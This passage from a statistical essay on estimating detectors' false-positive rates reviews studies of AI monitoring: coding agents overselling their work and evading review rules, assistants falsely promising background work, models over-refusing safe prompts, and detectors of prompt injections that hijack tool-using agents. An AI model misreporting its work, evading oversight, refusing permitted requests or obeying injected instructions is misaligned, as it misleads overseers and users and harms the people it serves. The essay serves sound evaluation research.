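| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| All overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| All monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |

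Both columns come from real use, yet severe overselling was many times more common in one than in the other. A natural rate depends on which users are sampled, and a single user can have a large effect on it. One developer accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half of those in the public sessions, possibly because that developer's instructions contained explicit review rules for the agent to break. Without those 41 cases, the severe evasion rate in the public sessions would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. A confidence interval that treated the 4,990 public sessions scored for evasion as independent would therefore be too narrow.

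Transluce put most of its checking into severe flags. Its researchers started from an informal description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts, had Claude Fable draft a detailed rubric, and rewrote the draft by hand where necessary. They ran the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked the cases marked severe, and revised it. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case that each severe flag was wrong and decide whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed and changed the rubric again. They instructed the final judge, Opus 5, to call a case severe only on strong evidence in the transcript and to treat anything unknown as not severe.

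All of this helps reduce false positives. The spot checks and the second model covered only cases that the judge had already marked as severe, so they couldn't reveal severe cases it had missed. Transluce also compared the judge with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, which could have exposed misses, but it gives neither the size of that set nor the result. Unlike the Ash audit, it reports no blinded review of a random sample of unflagged sessions. Transluce also found that lies of omission were hard to catch, because the judge has to check the whole transcript to confirm that something is missing. The severe rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

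False positives could still matter at these rates. If the judge wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless public sessions as severe overselling, more than a quarter of the 1.8% it flagged would be false. In Transluce's own sessions, the judge marked only about 0.1% of 3,627 as severe overselling. Even if every one of those flags was wrong, its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 0.1%. A random sample in which a detector rarely fires therefore puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate before anyone has labelled a conversation. That limit may not hold for the public sessions, which contained far more borderline behaviour for the judge to misread.

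### Failures nobody had defined

An enriched test set can contain only failures that its builder thought to collect, while real traffic also contains failures the builder didn't think of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for them. Judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, looking for signs that the user's mood has worsened. They then assess whether something the assistant did could have caused the change. Other steps group the resulting diagnoses into themes, so nobody has to specify a type of failure in advance.

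The search found some failures that would be hard to invent. In one conversation, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times, so the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and the assistant supplied one that deleted entire rows without a backup. The user noticed the mistake only after running the macro and losing the data. In a third, the assistant ended eight consecutive replies with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Any one of those replies would pass as a harmless control in a test set of single turns.

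Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful starting point but a fairly weak filter. If a doubling also applied to a failure with a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would still read about 500 conversations with deteriorating mood for each failure found. The method is also less useful when users don't react. The judges did find some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but in the WildChat study by Potts and Sudhof, users gave no overt sign of 79% of failures.

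Conversations chosen by mood are not a random sample, so the share of failures among them is not a base rate. To measure how well its judges work, OpenAI built a separate set that was enriched with failures rather than sampled at their natural rate. It drew this set from production conversations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. On that set, GPT-5 had a higher F1 as a judge than the older models o3 and o1, mostly because it missed fewer failures. The ranking is informative, but the F1 scores would be different on ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

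## The case for controls that closely resemble failures

Most conversations in a random sample of chatbot traffic look nothing like a failure. People ask for recipes, translations and help with spreadsheets, and testing a suicide-risk detector on those requests reveals very little about how well it works. Supporters of hard controls, which resemble the failure on the surface but don't contain it, argue that a test set should include many of them because false alarms come mainly from such conversations.

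Suppose, as an extreme case, that a detector for missed suicide risk flags only conversations containing the word "suicide". If the word appears in 80% of the failures and 1% of other conversations (illustrative numbers), this detector has the same true-positive and false-positive rates as the illustrative one. It would raise about six false alarms on a random sample of 600 conversations, which would seem acceptable. But it would also flag all of 200 conversations in which the user uses the word and the assistant responds properly, because it can't distinguish a missed risk from one that the assistant handled well.

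The 1% false-positive rate also depends on the mix of conversations in the sample. If a news story doubled the share of harmless conversations that mention suicide, the rate would double too, and nobody could have predicted the increase from the earlier rate alone.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents rather than chat, found a detector close to this extreme. It tested detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent will read, such as a web page. In the standard evaluation, the usual kind of probe separated attacks from controls almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve near 1.00. Yet it flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", which are matched cases without the injection, and 98% of look-alikes, which share an injection's formatting. A new classifier trained with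 both kinds of control flagged 17% of the twins and 11% of the look-alikes. These figures depend on the threshold (at another setting, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes), but the evaluation with standard controls missed a very large problem.

### Making hard controls

The closest control to a failure is the same conversation with only the failing part changed. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates this with a program that generates pairs of conversations for testing language-model judges. Both conversations in a pair draw on the same reference documents, such as a company's annual report. In one, the assistant makes a single mistake in a single turn, and in the other it handles the same difficulty properly. For example, if the documents can't answer the user's question, one assistant invents a confident answer and the other admits that it doesn't know. If the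 question is ambiguous, one guesses at the meaning and the other asks what the user means.

Tang and colleagues generated the flawed and unflawed conversations separately from matched turn-by-turn plans, and required the flawed turn to keep the tone and length of the others. They didn't insert an error into a finished conversation because a judge that sees both versions could find the error by comparing them. A detector that reads one conversation at a time can't make that comparison, so editing a single turn would give it a more closely matched control, as long as the edit left no telltale trace.

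RankJudge's main test gives no false-positive rate, because the judge has to pick the worse of two conversations and one of them always contains a flaw. To measure that rate, a builder would have to run the detector on the better conversations alone.

Near misses are also hard to label. Automated checks rejected 379 of RankJudge's 1,200 generated pairs. Tang and colleagues then read 120 of the surviving pairs on which the judges' performance differed, and found that 17 were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. These were concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest, so the researchers dropped the hardest 5% from the published test. That makes the labels more accurate, but some of the discarded pairs are probably valid and just difficult. A builder who dropped hard controls this way would tend to underestimate the false-positive rate.

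Another method is to list the surface cues that might fool a detector and write harmless cases for each. This follows research on over-refusal, in which a chat assistant turns down a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance to unsafe requests. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense ("kill a Python process"), some place the violence in a game, and others ask for a definition or ask about a historical event. The researchers also edited the safe prompts slightly to make 200 unsafe ones, such as one about killing a person. Without those, a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score, just as a detector that never flags anything has no false positives.

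Sorting the prompts by cue showed which kinds of safe prompt each model tended to refuse. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts overall, but 96% of dangerous-sounding requests in a safe context ("How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?") and 12% of questions about public figures and places. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% overall, but 52% of requests for the private details of fictional characters. The percentages for each type are rough because they come from 25 prompts, though differences this large are unlikely to be chance. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses categories in a similar way for intrusion detection. It labels each harmless look-alike with its cause, such as a nightly backup or an engineer responding to an outage, so that developers can trace each false alarm to what triggered it.

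Later over-refusal tests are longer and more specialised. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the ten types to 12 and adds multi-turn scenarios, where a model must consider the context. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research. It counts refusals of benign prompts as false positives and refusals of dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, as true positives.

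Researchers still use XSTest itself. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model that had just undergone safety training refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76% of its unsafe ones. But the prompts are public, so a low error rate on them may partly reflect training on similar examples.

A builder whose detector is already running can also collect its past false alarms. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic uses to group conversations by content. Anthropic ran it on conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged, and looked for groups that a language model rated as low concern. These included résumé advice, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers look for harmful use rather than failures by the assistant, but the method would work for either.

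Few people writing controls from a list of cues would have thought of Dungeons & Dragons. But past false alarms are specific to the detector that produced them. The same detector would have a false-positive rate near 100% on them, and a new detector might flag none of them while making different mistakes. Anthropic also treated the language model's ratings as correct, so some of these "false alarms" may have been real failures.

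### False alarms on scam-like conversations

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, July 2026) allows a comparison of ordinary and hard controls for one detector of scams between people. Several language-model agents follow a conversation, keep a running summary and warn the user if the conversation appears to be turning into a scam. The system caught 126 of 128 scams in the main test set and wrongly flagged four of 150 benign conversations, a false-positive rate of 2.7% (95% interval 1.0% to 6.7%).

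The researchers describe those 150 as generic human dialogue that looks nothing like a scam. They therefore wrote another 76 benign conversations that open as a scam might, with a text to a wrong number or a relative asking for money, but end harmlessly. The system flagged five of them, or 6.6% (2.8% to 14.5%):

| Type of benign conversation | Conversations | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong number | 10 | 2 |
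| Family emergency | 9 | 1 |
| Finance or cryptocurrency | 9 | 1 |
| Gift card | 10 | 1 |
| Recruiter | 9 | 0 |
| Bank alert | 10 | 0 |
| Marketplace | 10 | 0 |
| Customer support | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 76 | 5 |

The scam-like conversations caused false alarms about two and a half times as often as the other set, but the evidence for a difference is weak because there were only nine false alarms in all. If the two sets were equally difficult, five or more of the nine would fall in the smaller set by chance about one time in seven.

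The makeup of the 150 conversations suggests a much larger difference. Of these, 135 came from public collections of ordinary dialogue, and the researchers wrote the other 15 as hard controls. Their error analysis attributes the system's four remaining false positives to hard controls of this kind, which is consistent with all four being wrong-number exchanges. If the attribution is right, the system flagged four of the 15 hard controls (27%) and none of the 135 ordinary conversations. The 2.7% would then be an average of those two rates, weighted by how many conversations of each kind the researchers included, rather than a rate for ordinary dialogue.

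Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% "a realistic upper bound on deployment false alarms", but it isn't a reliable upper bound for the channels that scammers use. The 15 hard controls in the main set produced a rate four times as high, and the confidence interval for the 6.6% figure reaches 14.5%. The figure also averages eight types of conversation in nearly equal numbers. If half of a channel's benign conversations were wrong-number texts and the rest resembled the other seven types, the same results would imply a rate of about 12%. The rates for individual types are uncertain too, because a type with no false alarms in ten conversations could still have a true rate of more than 25%. For all the messages that arrive on someone's phone, 6.6% may well be too high, since most of them look nothing like a scam.

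The 76 conversations also contain no links, phone numbers or email addresses, which the researchers left out so that the detector would have to judge the conversation itself. But real bank alerts and recruiters' messages often contain them, and part of the system checks them. Disabling the part that classifies single messages reduced the false positives in the main test from four to three, so that part can add false alarms that the scam-like set would miss.

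The researchers acknowledge most of this in their limitations discussion. They describe the 76 conversations as a deliberate test near the decision boundary, not a sample of natural ones, and say that estimating a false-positive rate for deployment would require real benign conversations from the channels where scams arrive.

### Combining the rates

A rate from hard controls becomes an estimate for real use only after weighting. If the builder divides failure-free conversations into types that don't overlap and together cover all of them, the overall false-positive rate is

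f = Σ w_k · f_k,

where f_k is the detector's false-positive rate on type k and w_k is that type's share of real failure-free traffic. When failures are rare, this is almost the same as its share of all traffic.

As an illustration, suppose that hard cases make up 2% of traffic and the detector flags 6.6% of them, along with 0.5% of everything else. The overall rate is

0.02 × 6.6% + 0.98 × 0.5% ≈ 0.62%.

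If the builder pooled equal numbers of hard and ordinary controls, the measured false-positive rate would be 3.55%. At a base rate of 0.1% and a true-positive rate of 80%, precision is 11.4% using the weighted false-positive rate and 2.2% using the pooled one.

The example also shows a weakness in the case for hard controls. Only about a fifth of the false alarms come from hard cases, even though the detector is 13 times as likely to flag a hard case as an ordinary conversation. The rest come from ordinary conversations, because there are so many of them. Hard cases would account for most of the false alarms only if they were more common or the detector handled them worse. A test set made up entirely of hard controls can't show which group produces more false alarms, because it contains no evidence about the other 98% of traffic.

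In Corll's multi-turn attack study, all 121 false positives came from the 10,000 ordinary WildChat conversations. The detector flagged none of the 60 control conversations in which a single suspicious turn appeared among harmless ones. Some of the 121 may have been natural near misses, but not of the kind these controls represented.

Leaving hard cases out of a traffic sample makes the false-positive estimate too low. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) rightly warns against treating the flag rate on one test set's negative cases as a false-positive rate for benign traffic, since many of those cases were direct attacks. It instead measures the flag rate on about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chats. But it first removes conversations containing known unsafe keywords, which probably removes many of the harmless ones most likely to cause a false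 alarm.

Builders often don't know the weights, but they can estimate them from a small random sample of traffic. This only requires people to sort the conversations by type, which is usually quicker than deciding whether the assistant failed. If ten out of 500 failure-free conversations are hard cases, the estimated share is 2%, with an interval of roughly 1.1% to 3.6%. Across that interval, the overall false-positive rate in the example varies only from 0.57% to 0.72%.

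The rate on ordinary conversations can matter more. If the 0.5% came from five flags among 1,000 ordinary controls, its interval would run from about 0.2% to 1.2%, and the overall rate could range from about 0.3% to 1.3%.

The formula also assumes that the detector flags written hard controls as often as it flags real conversations of the same type. A sample large enough to estimate the weights may be far too small to check this assumption. At a false-positive rate of 6.6%, the ten hard cases in the sample of 500 would produce less than one false alarm on average.

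## Does a false-positive rate measured on controls hold in deployment?

Supporters of enriched test sets assume that a detector flags real failure-free conversations as often as it flags their controls. Supporters of natural sampling prefer not to rely on this assumption, and supporters of hard controls doubt that it holds when the test set consists of easy conversations.

Suppose that a detector gives each conversation a score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold t. The two rates are then

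f_test = P_test(score ≥ t | no failure)

f_real = P_real(score ≥ t | no failure).

The false-positive rates in testing and deployment agree at every threshold only if failure-free conversations produce the same distribution of scores in both. The true-positive rate carries over if conversations with failures also produce the same distribution of scores in both. This condition is weaker than the one Brabec and colleagues stated, which requires the conversations themselves to be alike. Controls can be shorter or older than real conversations, or cover different subjects, as long as those differences don't affect the scores, but a builder rarely knows in advance which differences will.

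The condition can fail either because the mix of conversation types differs in deployment or because the detector's false-positive rate on a single type changes. The rate might change if, perhaps, real users phrase things differently from the people who wrote the controls. Medical researchers have studied the first problem, a different mix, for decades.

### Medical tests and the choice of controls

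Students usually learn that only predictive values depend on how common a disease is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, but adds that study design and population can make them vary with prevalence.

The effect of study design can be large. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. They compared designs by the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the true-positive rate s and the false-positive rate f:

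diagnostic odds ratio = [s / (1−s)] / [f / (1−f)].

According to the summary in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, case-control studies overestimated performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population. By comparison, Lijmer and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 1.3 times as high (95% interval 1.0 to 1.9) when the people interpreting the reference test already knew the result of the test under study.

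A threefold error in the diagnostic odds ratio would matter a great deal for a rare failure. The illustrative detector, with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, has an odds ratio of 396. Suppose the real figure is 132. If the whole error is on the false-positive side, the real false-positive rate is 2.9%, and precision at a base rate of 0.1% falls from 7.4% to 2.7%. If the error is split evenly between the true-positive odds and the false-positive odds, the real true-positive rate is about 70%, the real false-positive rate is about 1.7%, and precision is 3.9%. We can't tell from the odds ratio alone which case applies.

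*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) covers 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Only one of the studies had no design deficiencies. Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had diagnostic odds ratios 1.5 times as high as those that did. Consecutive enrolment means taking every eligible patient in order of arrival, which leaves researchers little chance to skip awkward cases. It is the closest medical equivalent of sampling conversations from real traffic.

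The mix of patients probably explains these differences. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients in case-control studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as "the healthiest of the healthy". Healthy volunteers seldom have a condition that resembles the disease, whereas people in a clinic who don't have the disease are often there because their symptoms made a doctor suspect it. The recipe requests in a test of a suicide-risk detector are like the healthy volunteers, because they seldom resemble the conversations the detector is meant to catch.

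The mix can also make specificity appear to depend on prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows this with a model in which people have the disease if some underlying quantity exceeds a fixed cut-off. Lowering the population's average for that quantity makes the disease rarer. It also raises specificity and lowers sensitivity, with both varying by as much as 30%. Specificity rises because healthy people are now further below the cut-off on average, so fewer of them are just under it, and not because the disease is rarer.

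The deep vein thrombosis study in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* varied the number of controls per case from one to four, but always drew them from the same group of patients. Its accuracy estimates barely changed because the kind of control stayed the same.

The same thing could happen with conversations. The earlier suicide-risk detector wrongly flagged 30% of emotional but harmless conversations and 0.4% of other failure-free conversations, and its overall false-positive rate was about 1%. On a companionship app where emotional conversations make up, say, 40% of failure-free traffic, the overall rate would be about 12%. Missed suicide risk would probably be more common on the app too, so the false-positive rate would seem to rise with the base rate, even though the rate for each type of conversation was unchanged.

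Some tests are less affected by the choice of controls. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pools studies of a test for the tuberculosis bacterium's DNA. Removing the four studies that had recruited controls not suspected of having the disease did not materially change the overall results, and specificity in the remaining five was 99%, though five studies could still miss a moderate effect. A healthy volunteer and a patient with back pain from another cause both lack the bacterium's DNA, so it makes sense that the test would rarely flag either. Detectors for conversations rarely have such a direct marker to test for.

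### Benchmark text and real web pages

A much larger measurement is available for detectors of AI-written text, though it covers web pages rather than chats. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used two such detectors to estimate how much of the web is AI-written. One, the open version of Pangram, is a classifier trained on labelled examples. The other, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. The researchers set each detector's English threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on human-written benchmark text.

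They then ran both detectors on about 1.77 million pages that a web archive had collected before 2022. Capable language models were not yet in wide use, so the researchers counted every flag as a false positive. The rates were well above 1%:

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---:|---:|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English only, .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
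| English only, .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Visokay and colleagues also report that Pangram's rate on "English pages" ranged from 9.0% to 12.9% across tiers of sites, grouped by how central each site is in the web's network of links. That range fits the English-only and bilingual pages combined, for which the counts imply an overall rate of about 10.4%. It can't describe the English-only pages alone, whose rates by tier run from 2.5% to 7.9%.

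The 4.5% needs some adjustment because the researchers deliberately oversampled the most central sites, where Pangram made the most mistakes. Reweighting the tiers by their share of all web pages lowers Pangram's false-positive rate on English-only pages to roughly 3.2% and leaves Binoculars at about 3.1%. These results are approximate because the weights come from pages in every language. Both detectors therefore had about three times their false-positive rate on the benchmark. For the illustrative detector, a rise from 1% to 3.2% would cut precision at a base rate of 0.1% from 7.4% to 2.4%.

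The bilingual pages are a more serious problem for Pangram. The researchers ran them through the English version of the detector and got a 28.5% error rate, which English-only controls would not have revealed. They found that Pangram's false positives clustered within sites and suspected that page templates were triggering them, but they didn't establish why the error rate was so high on bilingual pages.

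The two detectors also had nearly opposite weaknesses. Binoculars did worst on short pages and Pangram on long ones, and the detector with the lower false-positive rate on .com sites had the higher rate on .edu sites. So a set of controls that is hard for one detector may be easy for another. Pangram 4, a newer commercial product, flagged only two of the 20,100 early pages the researchers tried it on, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

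Visokay and colleagues also allowed for the rates from before 2022 to change afterwards. Their statistical model lets each detector's specificity shift once after that date, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. A shift of one standard deviation would change a false-positive rate of 4.5% to either 2.8% or 7.2%. The choice of standard deviation is a judgement, since the later pages have no labels from which to estimate it.

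### Psychological-risk detectors on four kinds of chat

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, all at Microsoft, tested the same detectors on several collections of chats. The detectors flag eight behaviours in an assistant's replies that could contribute to user harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. The researchers don't try to detect the harm itself.

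They generated prompts designed to provoke these behaviours, collected 47,062 replies, and built four detectors. One is a linear classifier that works on embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers. The second is a small neural network on the same embeddings, and the third is a language-model judge. The fourth, a cascade, uses the linear classifier to pick out suspicious replies and counts a behaviour as present only if the judge agrees. The results were as follows:

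| Detector | Precision, generated replies | Precision, delusion-linked chats | Precision, companion chats | Share of WildChat replies flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear classifier | 76.3% | 65.6% | 38.1% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 79.6% | 67.9% | – | 3.8% |
| Judge | 80.1% | 88.4% | – | 0.4% |
| Cascade | 86.0% | 96.6% | 76.3% | 1.5% |

The delusion-linked chats are 177 replies from a public release of annotated conversations. The researchers checked all 91 flags that any detector raised on them. The companion chats are excerpts that users of Replika, a companionship app, posted on Reddit. The researchers checked a sample of 100 flags on these chats, so the estimates have wide intervals. The WildChat column covers 10,066 replies from ordinary conversations, for which the researchers did not report precision.

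Differences in base rate alone would change precision from one collection to another. Written as odds, the precision formula partly separates this effect from changes in the error rates:

precision / (1 − precision) = [b / (1−b)] × (s / f).

If only the base rate b changed, every detector's odds would change by the same factor. Between the generated replies and the delusion-linked chats, however, the linear classifier's odds fell from 3.2 to 1.9, while the judge's rose from 4.0 to 7.6. If these figures are comparable, the ratio of true-positive to false-positive rate must have changed for at least one of the two detectors. They are only roughly comparable, because the first column weights the eight behaviours equally, whereas the second appears to pool all the flags, and 91 flags is a small number.

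According to the WildChat column, the linear classifier's false-positive rate is at most about 3.2% per reply. The cascade's 1.5% is probably a mistake. The cascade flags a behaviour only when the judge also flags it, so it should not flag more replies than the judge's 0.4%. The judge's verdicts vary a little between runs, but probably not enough to explain a nearly fourfold difference. The cascade's reported rate also did not exceed 0.2% for any single behaviour, so the eight behaviours could add up to 1.5% only if almost all of them were at that maximum and were hardly ever flagged in the same reply.

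On the Replika chats, the judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body, far more than the trained classifiers did. Role-play may be the cause, since 77.1% of the flagged replies contained actions between asterisks, the usual way to write stage directions in a chat, compared with 25.1% of the unflagged ones. These figures imply that the judge flagged about 53% of replies with stage directions and 10% of those without.

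Whether those flags are false positives depends partly on the definition. Akpinar and colleagues count "my hand is on your back" as a claim to have a body. A reply that says the same thing between asterisks could be the same behaviour or just part of a story. The generated data did little to settle this because the researchers left out prompts that explicitly asked for role-play. That omission could also explain the classifiers' lower rates, since the classifiers had little chance to learn from such language. Akpinar and colleagues say more human labels are needed to decide whether the judge or the classifiers are right. Until then, the judge's false-positive rate on these chats could be close to zero or above 20%.

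### Hijacked agents

The most detailed study of this question is *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026). It examines detectors that search the record of an AI agent's calls to tools, such as email or payment services, for signs that a prompt injection has hijacked the agent.

They first audited eleven published evaluations. Where a test set contained both attacks and harmless runs, attacks made up 16% to 86% of it. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six reported no test on data from a second source. The researchers found these evaluations through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some.

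They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a public set of 12,536 synthetic runs. One of their detectors, which used tool names and general features such as run length, had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.879. At a threshold fixed on the training data, it caught 77.1% of the hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the others. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack caught. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

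The 19.2% false-positive rate is an average over a mix of harmless runs that the dataset's makers chose. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of hard negatives, the dataset's equivalent of hard controls, which made up 27% of the mix. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary runs and 3.9% with only hard negatives. The choice of controls alone can therefore change precision threefold, and nobody knows what mix a company's real agents would produce.

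The false-positive rate can also change on the same set of runs. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, so that every tool looked unfamiliar, this detector's rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The rate of a second detector, which reads the sequence of calls, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely fixed this for the sequence detector, whose rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. Chat detectors don't read tool names, so these figures don't apply to them, but the results show how badly a detector can perform on inputs its training didn't cover.

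Another detector converts each step into an embedding, so it can handle new tool names, but its false-positive rate also rose in an unfamiliar subject area. The rate was 0.1% on AgentDrift, but 10.6% when the researchers trained the detector on four of the dataset's five subject areas and tested it on the fifth, web browsing. It still ranked hijacked runs above harmless ones quite well there (AUROC 0.904), so the main problem was the threshold.

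### Moving to a second benchmark

The harder test was to apply detectors trained on AgentDrift to AgentDojo, a set of recorded runs by five commercial models. None ranked the runs better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the runs did contain patterns that a detector could learn.

The false-positive rates changed little in this test, but a stable false-positive rate is of little use unless the true-positive rate also holds up. The first detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, close to its 19.2% on AgentDrift, but it flagged only 22.5% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs. A detector based on word counts flagged no harmless runs on either dataset because it never flagged anything.

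The word-count detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, apparently because each category of run had its own generator template. The token "2026", for example, appeared in 74.2% of the benign training runs and 4.6% of the hijacked ones. Removing all digits barely affected the AUROC, so many other words must also have distinguished the categories. On AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none of the harmless ones. Generated test sets for chat could easily have similar flaws if one procedure writes the failures and another writes the controls.

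One detector, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It is a prompt released by Meta that has a language model judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues did not train it on either benchmark, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be slightly too high, since Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. The researchers suggest that the prompt may be closer to the behaviour that matters than word counts or run lengths are, although their study can't prove it.

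But good ranking did not produce usable alerts. With its standard decision rule and Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked runs and 3.8% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 32% (95% interval 20% to 59%) at the same attack rate. The 3.8% counts Claude's refusals to give a verdict as flags. Without them, the rate was 2.8%.

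On AgentDrift, however, the same prompt and model flagged 31.3% of the runs without a hijack, and precision at a 2% attack rate was 5.4%. A team that had tested only on AgentDojo would have underestimated the false-positive rate on AgentDrift by a factor of eight. The mix of controls could explain nearly all of this gap, because AgentDrift's harmless runs include a set of hard negatives and AgentDojo's do not. If Claude flagged every hard negative, it would have needed to flag only about 5.5% of the ordinary runs to reach 31.3%. The AgentDojo figure also comes from only 392 harmless runs, after the researchers removed 236 with fewer than two tool calls.

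Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts. They also tried using 200 unlabelled runs from a new subject area to adjust thresholds and restore the original share of flagged runs. This lowered the first detector's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. For the sequence detector, it cut the true-positive rate to 12–27%, assuming 2% of runs were hijacked. Adjusting the threshold controls the number of alerts, but it can't restore a detector's ability to tell failures from harmless cases.

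Unlabelled traffic is still useful for a first check when failures are rare. If a detector flagged 1% of the controls but flags 4% of live conversations, either failures are far more common than the builder thought or the false-positive rate is higher in deployment. Similar rates are weaker evidence, because the word-count detector would have passed this check on AgentDojo without catching any attacks.

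## Are unlabelled controls free of failures?

Unlabelled traffic can also supply the controls. A builder takes, say, 20,000 ordinary conversations, assumes that none contains the failure, and counts every flag as a false positive. These controls take little work to prepare because nobody reads them, and they are realistic because real users wrote them. They are also plentiful, which matters for a detector that rarely raises a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a set of 1,000 controls would more likely than not produce no false positives.

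But controls drawn from real traffic contain the failure as often as real traffic does. For a common failure, this invalidates the test. If 18% of the controls contained a failure, as in the earlier WildChat count, a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 15% of them, and nearly all of those flags would be correct. For a rare failure, the assumption that controls are free of it is almost true, and whether that is good enough depends on the detector.

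### How hidden failures inflate the rate

Write b for the contamination rate, the share of controls that contain the failure. With s for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate, the detector flags this share of the controls:

q = b·s + (1−b)·f.

A builder who presumes that every control is free of the failure takes q as the false-positive rate. The estimate is then too high by

q − f = b·(s − f).

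With b = 0.1% and s = 80%, the formula gives:

| True false-positive rate | Apparent false-positive rate | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.08% | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 0.28% | 1.4 |
| 0.05% | 0.13% | 2.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 9.0 |

Contamination raises the measured false-positive rate by about 0.08 percentage points in every row. This makes little difference for the illustrative detector, whose true rate of 1% is measured as 1.08%, but it more than doubles a true rate of 0.05%, to 0.13%. Contamination therefore starts to matter when the false-positive rate is about as small as the contamination rate, and it distorts the estimates most for detectors with the lowest false-positive rates. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.05% has a precision of 62%, but putting the measured 0.13% into the precision formula would give 38%.

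Contamination also makes a detector that catches more failures appear to raise more false alarms. Suppose a second detector has the same false-positive rate of 0.05% but catches only 50% of failures. It would flag 0.10% of the controls, against 0.13% for the first, and a builder comparing the two would think the second raised fewer false alarms.

The area under the ROC curve gives no warning of this. Contamination of 0.1% would lower an area of 0.950 only to about 0.9496.

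The contamination rate can also be well above 0.1% if the controls come from a source where failures are common. In MALT, for example, METR expects about 6% of the presumed-benign runs to be mislabelled.

### Reviewing only the flagged controls

A builder can correct most of this error by reading only the flagged controls. For example, if 20 of 20,000 controls contain the failure, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% might flag 16 of those 20, plus about ten false positives. Reading these 26 controls at five minutes each takes a little over two hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for the whole set. Removing the 16 failures leaves ten false positives among 19,984 controls, which gives the correct rate of 0.05%. With only ten false positives, the 95% interval still runs from about 0.02% to 0.09%.

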